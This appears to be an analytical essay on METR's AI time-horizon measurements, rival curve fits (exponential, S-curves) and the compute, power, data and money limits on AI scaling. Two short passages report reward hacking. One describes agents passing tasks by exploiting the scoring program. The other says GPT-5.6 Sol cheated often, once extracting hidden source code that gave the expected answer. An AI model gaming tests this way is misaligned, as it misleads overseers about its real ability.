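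Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, The Decoder reports. Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, so the shorter figure is often more useful. A commenter on the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* says the two horizons have historically risen in lockstep. If so, the choice of success rate changes the curve's level but not its growth rate.

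Because a program scores each task, an agent can sometimes pass by exploiting the program instead of doing the work. How METR counts these runs can change the horizon a good deal. Suppose an agent honestly completes half of the four-hour tasks and passes another 10% by cheating. If β is 0.5, counting the cheating as success raises its horizon from 4 hours to 7.

**The link between length and difficulty.** METR's curve assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

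The reanalysis tested its version of METR's method by fitting it to some groups of tasks and predicting the results on the others. This version did better than METR's on all 12 scores, though most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the two methods give nearly the same answer. The reanalysis therefore doesn't overturn the exponential trend, which it explicitly doesn't challenge, but it does suggest that some of the early rise overstates the gain in ability.

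The relationship between task length and difficulty could change for tasks longer than a day. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should stay the same for tasks that METR hasn't written yet. Even if ability improves at its usual pace, the horizon will rise sharply over lengths where difficulty increases slowly and seem to level off where difficulty increases steeply.

### Benchmarks and real work

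The most serious doubt about the time horizon is whether it applies to real jobs. Witkin lists ways METR's tasks differ from real work, which METR acknowledges. The tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents and rarely limit resources, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. If these differences make real work harder for AI, the measured horizon overstates the length of real tasks that AI can complete. If their effect also changes as systems improve, the measured growth rate is wrong too.

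*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a test in which researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars and six days. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents dropped promising ideas after testing them on poor data, and left more than half of one budget unspent. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the results.

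METR has also tried measuring in dollars. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a human and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimates, very uncertainly, that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. These figures don't yet cover a long enough period to show a growth curve.

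AI companies published better data on real work in autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish tasks from the company's researchers on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

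In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam compared these internal data, and similar data from Google, with benchmark-based estimates at an 80% success rate. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that agents reliably handled real research tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

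OpenAI's two sets of success rates are enough for a rough check. If METR's type of curve passes through the middle of each range of task lengths, it gives these horizons.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

These numbers are crude, because each curve rests on only two points and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the 80% horizon is close to the one Naam's ratios imply, and it barely grows. But the 50% horizon doubles every five months in the same data, which is fairly close to METR's long-run trend. So on OpenAI's real tasks, the two horizons seem to grow at different rates. Agents are getting much better at jobs they usually fail, while remaining unreliable at short ones. How fast real-world progress looks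 depends heavily on how much reliability a job requires.

One of three objections that Naam's post considers is that the ECI may be the wrong basis for the comparison. The 26.7-hour figure comes from converting ECI scores into time horizons, not from a METR measurement, and it lies well beyond the range where METR trusts its own measurements. It also looks high. METR measured 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, and growth from there at the 89-day rate would give about 4 hours by September. That would cut the gap with OpenAI's internal horizon from 133-fold to about 20-fold, which is still very large.

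Another objection is that some real tasks are impossible. METR's tasks are known to be doable, at least where it has human times, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that can't work. Even a small share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which at the October slope cuts its 80% horizon to about a third. If 18% are impossible, the horizon shrinks about 30-fold, and at 20% no agent could have an 80% horizon, however capable. Without knowing how many of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, nobody can say how much of the gap reflects weak agents.

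The growth rate is also uncertain because OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, as the company warns, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The figures overstate progress if researchers learned to hand over the jobs that agents do well, but understate it if they trusted better agents with messier jobs.

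The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam has little data to test this, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures and, he says, made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report on the company. Naam cites a capability update from 20 November 2026 as part of METR's effort to make its benchmarks more like real work.

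## One S-curve or several: what the task-length data show

Several groups have fitted curves to METR's time horizons and got very different results. One curve had already passed its inflection point in June 2025, while another reaches century-long tasks before 2030. The groups used much the same data, so they disagree mainly because they assumed different shapes for the curve.

### A single S-curve through fifteen models

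Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania have made the most detailed case that the horizon is levelling off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's 50% horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted this curve:

h = γ · σ(δ1 · d + δ2), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

This is the standard logistic curve, where h is a model's horizon, d is its release date and γ is the curve's ceiling. They fitted γ, δ1 and δ2 by minimising the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the measured horizons and the curve. The best-fitting curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. Its mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, as the size of these numbers suggests,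 the typical error is about 5 minutes for the S-curve and about 18 for the exponential.

That isn't decisive, because squared error in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the newest models, which have much longer horizons. If a curve passes at half of each model's measured horizon, the error is the same size for every model on a logarithmic chart, but the squared error in minutes is far larger for models with longer horizons.

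| Model | Measured horizon | Squared error of a curve at half that height |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | 0.0003 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 minutes | 18 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 39 minutes | 384 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 4,692 |

The figure for GPT-5 comes from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread that follows METR's results. The others come from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A curve fitted this way can miss the early models by large multiples with almost no increase in its total squared error. For METR's exponential, that total is about 5,100 across all 15 models, and a miss of 71 minutes on the newest model alone would produce about as much.

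The comparison is also uneven. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues then scored it on errors in minutes, which is what they had minimised when fitting their own curve. Their curve also has three adjustable parameters to METR's two, and they scored both curves on the data used to fit them. They concede most of this, writing that the comparison "is not fair" and that there are too few models for a proper test on new data. They don't discuss how much more weight their measure gives the newest models.

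Ge and colleagues give no figure for the ceiling, but the inflection point gives a rough one, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling there. The horizon was 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, according to tdo. This puts the fitted curve at about 1 hour 45 minutes at its inflection point in early June, so it levels off at around three and a half hours.

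The horizon had passed that level before the paper appeared. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and added the model to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date. The model is not among the 15 in the fit.

Opus 4.6 is a cleaner test because it came out in February 2026, after all these fits. METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with wide uncertainty. Simple calculations show what various curves would have predicted for it.

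| Method | Horizon in February 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Logistic curve of Ge and colleagues | at most 3.5 hours |
| Straight line through o1 and GPT-5 | 3.5 hours |
| METR's original exponential, doubling every 207 days | 2.6 hours |
| Growth from GPT-5, doubling every 89 days | 9.4 hours |

The straight line is included because Ge and colleagues conclude that growth is "plateauing or possibly linear". The figure for METR's exponential is calculated backwards from Kwa and colleagues' central forecast of a one-working-month horizon (167 hours) in mid-2029. The 89-day rate is METR's estimate for models since 2024.

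These predictions are based on METR's old task set, while the 12-hour figure comes from the new one. When METR (2026) switched task sets in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. If we raise every prediction by 55%, all except the 89-day exponential are still below 6 hours. The S-curve was too low, but so was METR's original exponential, because growth had sped up.

Ge and colleagues say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. They are right about the fragility, since adding one adjustable number to the curve keeps it close to the recent data but completely changes the forecast. The conference version, *Position*, has a bolder title, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", which claims more than the analysis can support. The abstract keeps the disclaimer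 and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

They are less fair to METR, writing that it had fitted a sigmoid, found an inflection point far in the future and ruled out an early plateau on that basis. The appendix they cite contains no such estimate. Kwa and colleagues point out there that the early part of any logistic curve looks much like an exponential. Without evidence that horizons are levelling off, they write, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". They had data on only 11 leading models, and thought that curves with more adjustable parameters would probably overfit.

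A logistic curve can fit the data well, but the data can't determine its ceiling. METR mentions this problem on its tracker page, but also, a little loosely, calls the curve "a poor fit" because the growth has shown no sign of slowing.

### Base models and reasoning as two S-curves

Ge and colleagues also propose a more interesting model, in which the horizon depends on two technologies. One is the base model, which improves as developers add data and computing power. The other is reasoning. Since o1-preview in September 2024, developers have explicitly trained models to work through a problem in written steps before they answer. The formula multiplies the two:

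horizon = γ1 · base · (1 + γ2 · reasoning).

Base and reasoning each follow a logistic curve from 0 to 1, and reasoning is 0 for models without it. If γ2 were 9, fully developed reasoning would make the horizon ten times as long as it would be with the base model alone.

The fit puts the inflection point of the base curve on 21 November 2024 and that of the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. On this account, bigger models and more data drove the early growth until the cost became prohibitive, and reasoning took over at about the right time to make the two S-curves look like one exponential.

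Ge and colleagues compare three shapes for the two components and take the results as a sign that S-curves are more plausible, but scores like these are poor evidence about which shape is right. The mean squared error is 204 with S-curves, 512 with flexible curves called splines, and 2,875 with exponentials. The version with exponentials contains METR's simple exponential as a special case, because setting γ2 to zero removes reasoning altogether. It could therefore have matched that curve's error of 340, but its actual error is more than eight times as large. This is presumably because they fitted all three versions to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks, then scored them on horizons in minutes.

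The two-part model's forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flatten. On 6 June 2026, the reasoning curve is at half its ceiling, so the bracket in the formula can at most double after that. The base curve is already past half its ceiling, so it can at most double too. In this model, the horizon can therefore grow less than fourfold from its June 2026 level. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach that limit in January 2027.

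### The theorem on staggered S-curves

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about what happens when many such technologies multiply. It covers k technologies, each on its own logistic curve, with inflection points spaced evenly at a distance α of at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα),

where x is time. The theorem gives upper and lower limits for f in three periods.

1. Before time 0, f grows almost exactly exponentially, at rate k.
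2. From time 0 to the last inflection point, at kα, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²).
3. After the last inflection point, f stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

Ge and colleagues call the middle period "squared exponential growth", but it is slower than exponential growth because the squared term in the exponent is negative. The growth rate is k − x/α, which drops by one each time another technology passes its inflection point.

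Looking at the technologies one by one gives the same result. Each grows at a rate of 1 when far below its ceiling, one half at its inflection point, and almost zero near the ceiling. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so the total rate starts near k and can only fall. The table shows this for three technologies with inflection points at times 4, 8 and 12.

| Time | Growth rate | Growth over the next 4 units of time |
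| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.98 | 81,000-fold |
| 4 | 2.48 | 2,900-fold |
| 8 | 1.50 | 56-fold |
| 12 | 0.52 | 2-fold |
| 16 | 0.02 | 1.02-fold |

The percentage growth rate of a product of this kind falls from the start, however many technologies there are and however far apart they are, so the theorem's formula can't produce a doubling time that gets shorter. In METR's data, the doubling time since 2024 is less than half as long as it is over the whole series.

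The formula fails here because it assumes that every technology is growing from the start. A technique with an inflection point in 2030 would already be adding its full growth rate in 2019, years before anyone had invented it. The two-part model avoids this with the 1 in its bracket. The bracket equals 1 and adds no growth until reasoning arrives, and then growth can speed up. So the model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data allows shorter doubling times, but their theorem is about a different model. Both models must eventually level off, which is nearly obvious because each has a fixed number of technologies and each technology has a ceiling.

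### If new techniques keep arriving

The most important assumption is that the number of technologies is fixed. Suppose instead that a new technique arrives every two years, and that each one eventually makes the horizon ten times as long. The horizon then rises in waves, each of them an S-curve. Over a decade it grows 100,000-fold, equivalent to doubling every seven months. If the techniques came every year, the doubling time would be 3.6 months. If they kept coming every two years but each brought a smaller gain than the last, growth would slow, though any single wave could still look impressive.

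Ge and colleagues accept this. They read METR's exponential as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep coming. They agree that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but object that nothing guarantees the next one. They write that judging whether to expect another advance on the scale of reasoning requires domain knowledge and can't be done from data on past growth.

That seems right, but it leaves little support for their own forecast of a plateau. Fitting a two-part model requires knowing what the parts are, and people know this only afterwards. A curve fitted to base models in the summer of 2024 would have had no term for reasoning. It also isn't clear that reasoning is one technology. Ge and colleagues note that both components could be split further, into data, training methods and network design among other things, but that companies publish too little for anyone to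 do it. If reasoning is many smaller improvements, some of which nobody has made yet, a single inflection point in June 2026 doesn't mean much.

The airspeed record is a good parallel. An S-curve fitted to the speeds of piston aircraft would have put the ceiling too low, because jets replaced them, but the succession of new engine types eventually ended. People who expect new AI techniques to keep replacing old ones are in effect predicting that researchers will keep having good ideas and that someone will keep funding them. That prediction may well be correct, but the shape of the curve so far is weak evidence for it.

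### Four shapes that fit equally well

A more careful statistical analysis of METR's data gives little support for confidence about the curve's shape. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a post on LessWrong, uses METR's newer task set and models up to GPT-5.2. It uses the models' successes and failures to jointly estimate each model's ability, each task's difficulty, and a curve for how ability rises with release date. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each quantity as well as a best estimate.

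A straight line in ability again means exponential growth in the horizon. The author tried four shapes:

- a straight line
- a quadratic curve, which bends upward
- a power law, which can bend either way
- an S-curve with a ceiling on ability.

All four fit about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differ by at most about 6 points, which the author treats as a tie. But they give very different dates for when AI will succeed at half of the tasks that take people a month, and at half of those that take 125 years. The author chose 125 years because the forecasting group AI Futures uses it as its threshold for automating coding. The brackets show 95% ranges.

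| Shape of the ability curve | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

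So the same data are compatible with AI doing month-long tasks in late 2027 and with AI never doing them. The author writes, "Your priors rule here," meaning that the forecast depends mostly on what people believed before they saw the data. The range within each row is also narrow, so someone who looked only at the straight line would think the date of month-long tasks was known to within about 14 months.

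The data do count against a gradual slowdown in which growth never stops. A power law can describe that kind of growth, but the fitted curve rose faster than an exponential. A straight-line fit gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a range from 3.7 to 5.1. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, but the data barely changed the range of dates assumed at the start.

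Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original paper, replied that METR has data going back to 2019 and that the more exotic shapes probably wouldn't fit the early models well. He guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. The author then refitted all four shapes to all of METR's models, and their scores moved even closer together, to within about 3 points. Adding the early models introduced a visible kink around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, which none of the smooth curves fits well. The author hasn't tried a line with a break in it.

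The true uncertainty is wider than the table suggests, because the analysis treats METR's human working times as exact. Alex Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, commented that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks have times from people who did them, and the rest are estimates. He recalled hearing that, for tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. This matters especially for the S-curve question, because any levelling off would show up first on the longest tasks.

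The author also disputes METR's horizons at 80% success, which become about ten times shorter when the analysis accounts for how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Barry's own Bayesian model gave horizons about twice as long as METR's, so the correct figures are far from settled. The dispute concerns the height of the curve more than its shape. With the shorter horizons, AI is projected to reach 80% success on one-month tasks 11 to 20 months later, depending on the curve.

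### Evidence that progress sped up

Fitting a curve to old data is much easier than predicting new data, so the better test is to hide recent results and see which curve comes closest to them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this with eight curves. It fits each curve to the results up to a certain date, measures how far the curve misses over the following six months, then moves the date forward and repeats. It does this for four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems.

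Three of the four measures, all but WeirdML, showed strong evidence of acceleration. On those three, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is two to three times as steep. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test can't determine the exact growth rate.

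WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. The measures that did accelerate are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so models are easy to train by trial and error. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. WeirdML may also have too little history to show a change, since its data begin only about a year before the reasoning models.

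None of the eight curves in Epoch AI's test has a ceiling, so the test can't show whether AI is on an S-curve. It does make the single S-curve of Ge and colleagues look unlikely, because a logistic curve only gets less steep on a logarithmic scale, and the lines for METR's horizon and the ECI got steeper. The two-part model is still consistent with the data, since the early part of a second S-curve would look like the steep new line that begins with reasoning models. A lasting change of pace would look the same, and Epoch AI's data end in spring 2026, before the two possibilities should diverge.

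Epoch AI also warns against giving reasoning all the credit. Within the same few months, developers began using more computing power when models answer questions, putting more effort into trial-and-error training, and having models write out their reasoning. The data can't separate the effects of these changes, so if there is a second S-curve, nobody knows exactly which technology it belongs to.

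### What the 2026 releases add

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which for a while looked like the start of an even faster trend. Anthropic measures its models on its own version of the ECI, which includes some internal benchmarks. On that index, Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months.

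Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up depended on where it put the break in the trend. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. Since moving the break by one model more than doubles the estimate, the estimate mostly reflects a single data point.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought it was too early to tell. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview roughly on trend on Epoch AI's public index. He thought the most plausible explanations were that the result was a fluke or that Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of computing power for one training run, which would bring future gains forward without raising the long-run pace. The next model, Opus 4.7, returned to the older trend, though Forecasting AI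 Futures notes that Anthropic announced it only nine days later, probably too soon to benefit from Mythos Preview.

The same article calculated that if the horizon doubled every month from then on, AI would be handling tasks of about 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026. It called such growth unlikely, and nothing like it has happened.

Good measurements became scarce when they would have been most useful. METR's tasks were too short to measure Mythos Preview's horizon precisely. In June, when reasoning passes its inflection point in the two-part model, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how cheating was treated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

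On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The update includes much longer tasks and finds that the exponential trend has continued, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on reporting by The Information. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

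A working week is about 40 hours, more than eleven times the ceiling that the single S-curve implies. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to 40 hours for a model released in September means one doubling every four months, close to the reported rate. The two figures come from different task sets, so the match is rough, but it shows no sign of a slowdown or a new burst. If the rate holds, a model with a horizon of one working month would come out around April 2027, two years before the central forecast in METR's original paper. That would be in line with the paper's faster forecast, which Kwa and colleagues based only on the 2024 and 2025 trend.

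The data have not ruled out the two-part model, but if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass that model's limit early in 2027. Ge and colleagues could then refit the model with a later inflection point for reasoning, or add a third technology. Either change would be reasonable on its own, but a model whose ceiling is raised whenever the data reach it forecasts no better than an exponential.

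There are signs of both faster and slower growth outside METR's public chart. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, but the range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, and Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could also fit a one-off jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace. By contrast, Naam points out that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real research tasks has grown slowly, and Faisal reports that no model reached the human standard on work that calls for judgement. Together with the WeirdML result, this evidence makes it plausible that progress on tasks with checkable answers follows a separate curve from progress on tasks without them, and that only the first has been growing at the well-known rate.

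The best argument for a coming slowdown is based on limits to computing budgets rather than on curve fitting. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that task length has recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that this growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that by then reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, will take up a sizeable share of all spending on computing power, so developers will no longer be able to expand it faster than their total budgets. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet, but the forecast period has another year to run.

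## How long the inputs can keep growing

An argument from computing budgets is easier to check than a fitted curve, because anyone can count chips, power stations and dollars. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) is the most useful starting point. The computing power used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI asked whether any physical limit would stop that growth before 2030.

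Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP (single arithmetical operations). If training compute grows fourfold a year, a run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times as many. Epoch AI concluded that such a run would probably be feasible, and estimated how large a run each resource would allow. The last column of this table is a simple extrapolation of when fourfold annual growth from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would reach those limits.

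| Resource | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) | When fourfold growth gets there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2028 to 2031 |
| Chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 2029 to 2032 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | end of 2028 to 2034 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 | 2031 to 2034 |

Epoch AI expected electricity to run short first, then chips, and mostly left open whether companies would want to pay. The dates are rough because supplies of power and chips keep growing too. Latency is also a limit, because training steps must run one after another and each takes a minimum time no matter how many chips share the work.

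### Training compute

Nobody outside the companies can say whether the largest runs have stayed on this path, because Epoch AI has little data on the leading closed models after early 2025. A company's total computing power is better known, though it includes what is used to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so it did grow about fourfold a year. Spending has kept pace since then. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and shows its compute spending growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

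The world's supply of AI computing power is growing more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. So far, the change looks more like a return to slower exponential growth after a one-year surge than an S-curve leveling off, though either would make the line on a logarithmic chart less steep.

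The leading companies' computing power can grow faster than the world's total only if they take a larger share of the world's AI chips. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with a combined 20% of the world's AI compute and grow fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If the total grew only 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which new chip sales are growing, the two companies would have all the world's AI compute in about three and a half years.

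Developers have less room to increase their share of the world's AI compute if more of them are competing for it. The five best-supplied developers probably had a little under half of that compute at the end of 2025, so as a group they can roughly double their share once. At the growth rates in the illustration, that takes about two and a half years, until mid-2028. After that, their combined compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. Its growth would slow from fourfold to perhaps 2.5-fold or threefold a year, which is still exponential.

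### Chips and memory

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that chip makers could supply about 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run by 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. The bottlenecks it named were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which mounts the processor and memory together. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists the same two, rather than the processors themselves, as the actual limits on production in 2025.

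The number of chips also looks to be on course. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier. If annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold each year, the total will pass 130 million by the end of 2027 and 340 million by the end of 2028. The 2024 study assumed that one company could put about 26% of America's AI power capacity into a single training run. If a company could use the same share of the world's chips, it would have 100 million H100-equivalents for a run early in 2029.

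Supply is nevertheless short today. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, and it estimates that demand for the text that models produce is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. But a shortage of this kind also gives manufacturers a reason to expand.

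### Electricity

Power needs grow more slowly than compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run on the scale expected for 2030 would use 5,000 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. Better chips would cut the power needed by a factor of 4, less precise arithmetic by a factor of 2 and longer training by a factor of 3. The run would therefore need about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI thought single sites would likely supply 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and that a company could get more by linking several sites.

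The largest sites are slightly ahead of that. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee first, at about 0.95 GW. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, a 5 GW site would arrive in autumn 2028. Total capacity has grown faster still. The 2024 study's central estimate was that North America's AI data centres would grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW in 2030. By mid-2026, according to Epoch AI (2026), AI computing was already drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide.

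Computing capacity can't keep growing for long at the leading companies' pace. OpenAI's capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, when it reached 1.9 GW. Five more years of tripling would bring it to about 460 GW at the end of 2030, nearly as much as the average output of all American power stations in 2023, which was 477 GW. OpenAI forecasts only a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12, its capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year in 2026 and 2027, more slowly than in the previous two years.

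In the meantime, the difficulty is connecting data centres to the grid. Together they use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), but they cluster in a few places. Axios' *Future of Energy* (2026) reports a BloombergNEF projection that they will use about 12% of American power in 2030. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes developers who can't wait for the grid and plan their own gas-fired plants. Satellite images show that many of these plants are at an early stage. Developers have also signed conditional deals for 45 GW of small nuclear reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024. Slow connections limit how fast capacity can grow now, but they don't set a maximum.

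### Training data

Estimates vary more for data than for any other resource, and data also has the least new evidence. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words and would grow by half by 2030. It thought that images, audio and video might triple the usable total. After adjusting for quality and repetition, it estimated that developers would have between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens, the word fragments that models process.

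The top of that range is 50 times the bottom, but it allows a training run about 3,000 times as large, because a larger run uses both a larger model and more text. Compute therefore grows roughly with the square of the data, so if compute grows fourfold each year, data only has to double. Text runs short around the end of 2028 at the bottom of the range and lasts until 2034 at the top.

The estimate matters less than it did in 2024, because developers now put more of their effort into reinforcement learning, which requires problems with checkable answers. Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how many more of these problems could be written.

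### Money

The nearest limit is money. After the first-quarter results of 2026, Yahoo Finance's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026) put the planned capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet for the year at $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025 according to Tom's Hardware. By October they planned to spend $720–740 billion, by Fitzgerald's count, and they had spent over $210 billion in the third quarter.

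Until recently, these companies could cover all their spending from their earnings. In the first nine months of 2026, they invested $497 billion and took in $498 billion from their operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Investment had risen by 93% in a year and operating cash by 24%. The next table extends both trends, using 77% annual growth for spending and assuming world output of about $115 trillion a year.

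| Year | Spending, up 77% a year ($ billion) | Share of today's world output | Operating cash, up 24% a year ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 725 | 0.6% | 664 |
| 2027 | 1,283 | 1.1% | 823 |
| 2028 | 2,271 | 2.0% | 1,021 |
| 2029 | 4,020 | 3.5% | 1,266 |
| 2030 | 7,116 | 6.2% | 1,570 |

If spending by the four companies kept growing at 77% a year, it would pass $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of the present output of the United States, and would overtake today's world output around 2035. For comparison, The Information combines a McKinsey projection of 156 GW of data centres by 2030 with a cost of up to $50 billion per gigawatt to estimate a total investment approaching $7 trillion. On the 77% trend, the four companies would spend that much in 2030 alone, and $15.4 trillion over the five years to 2030.

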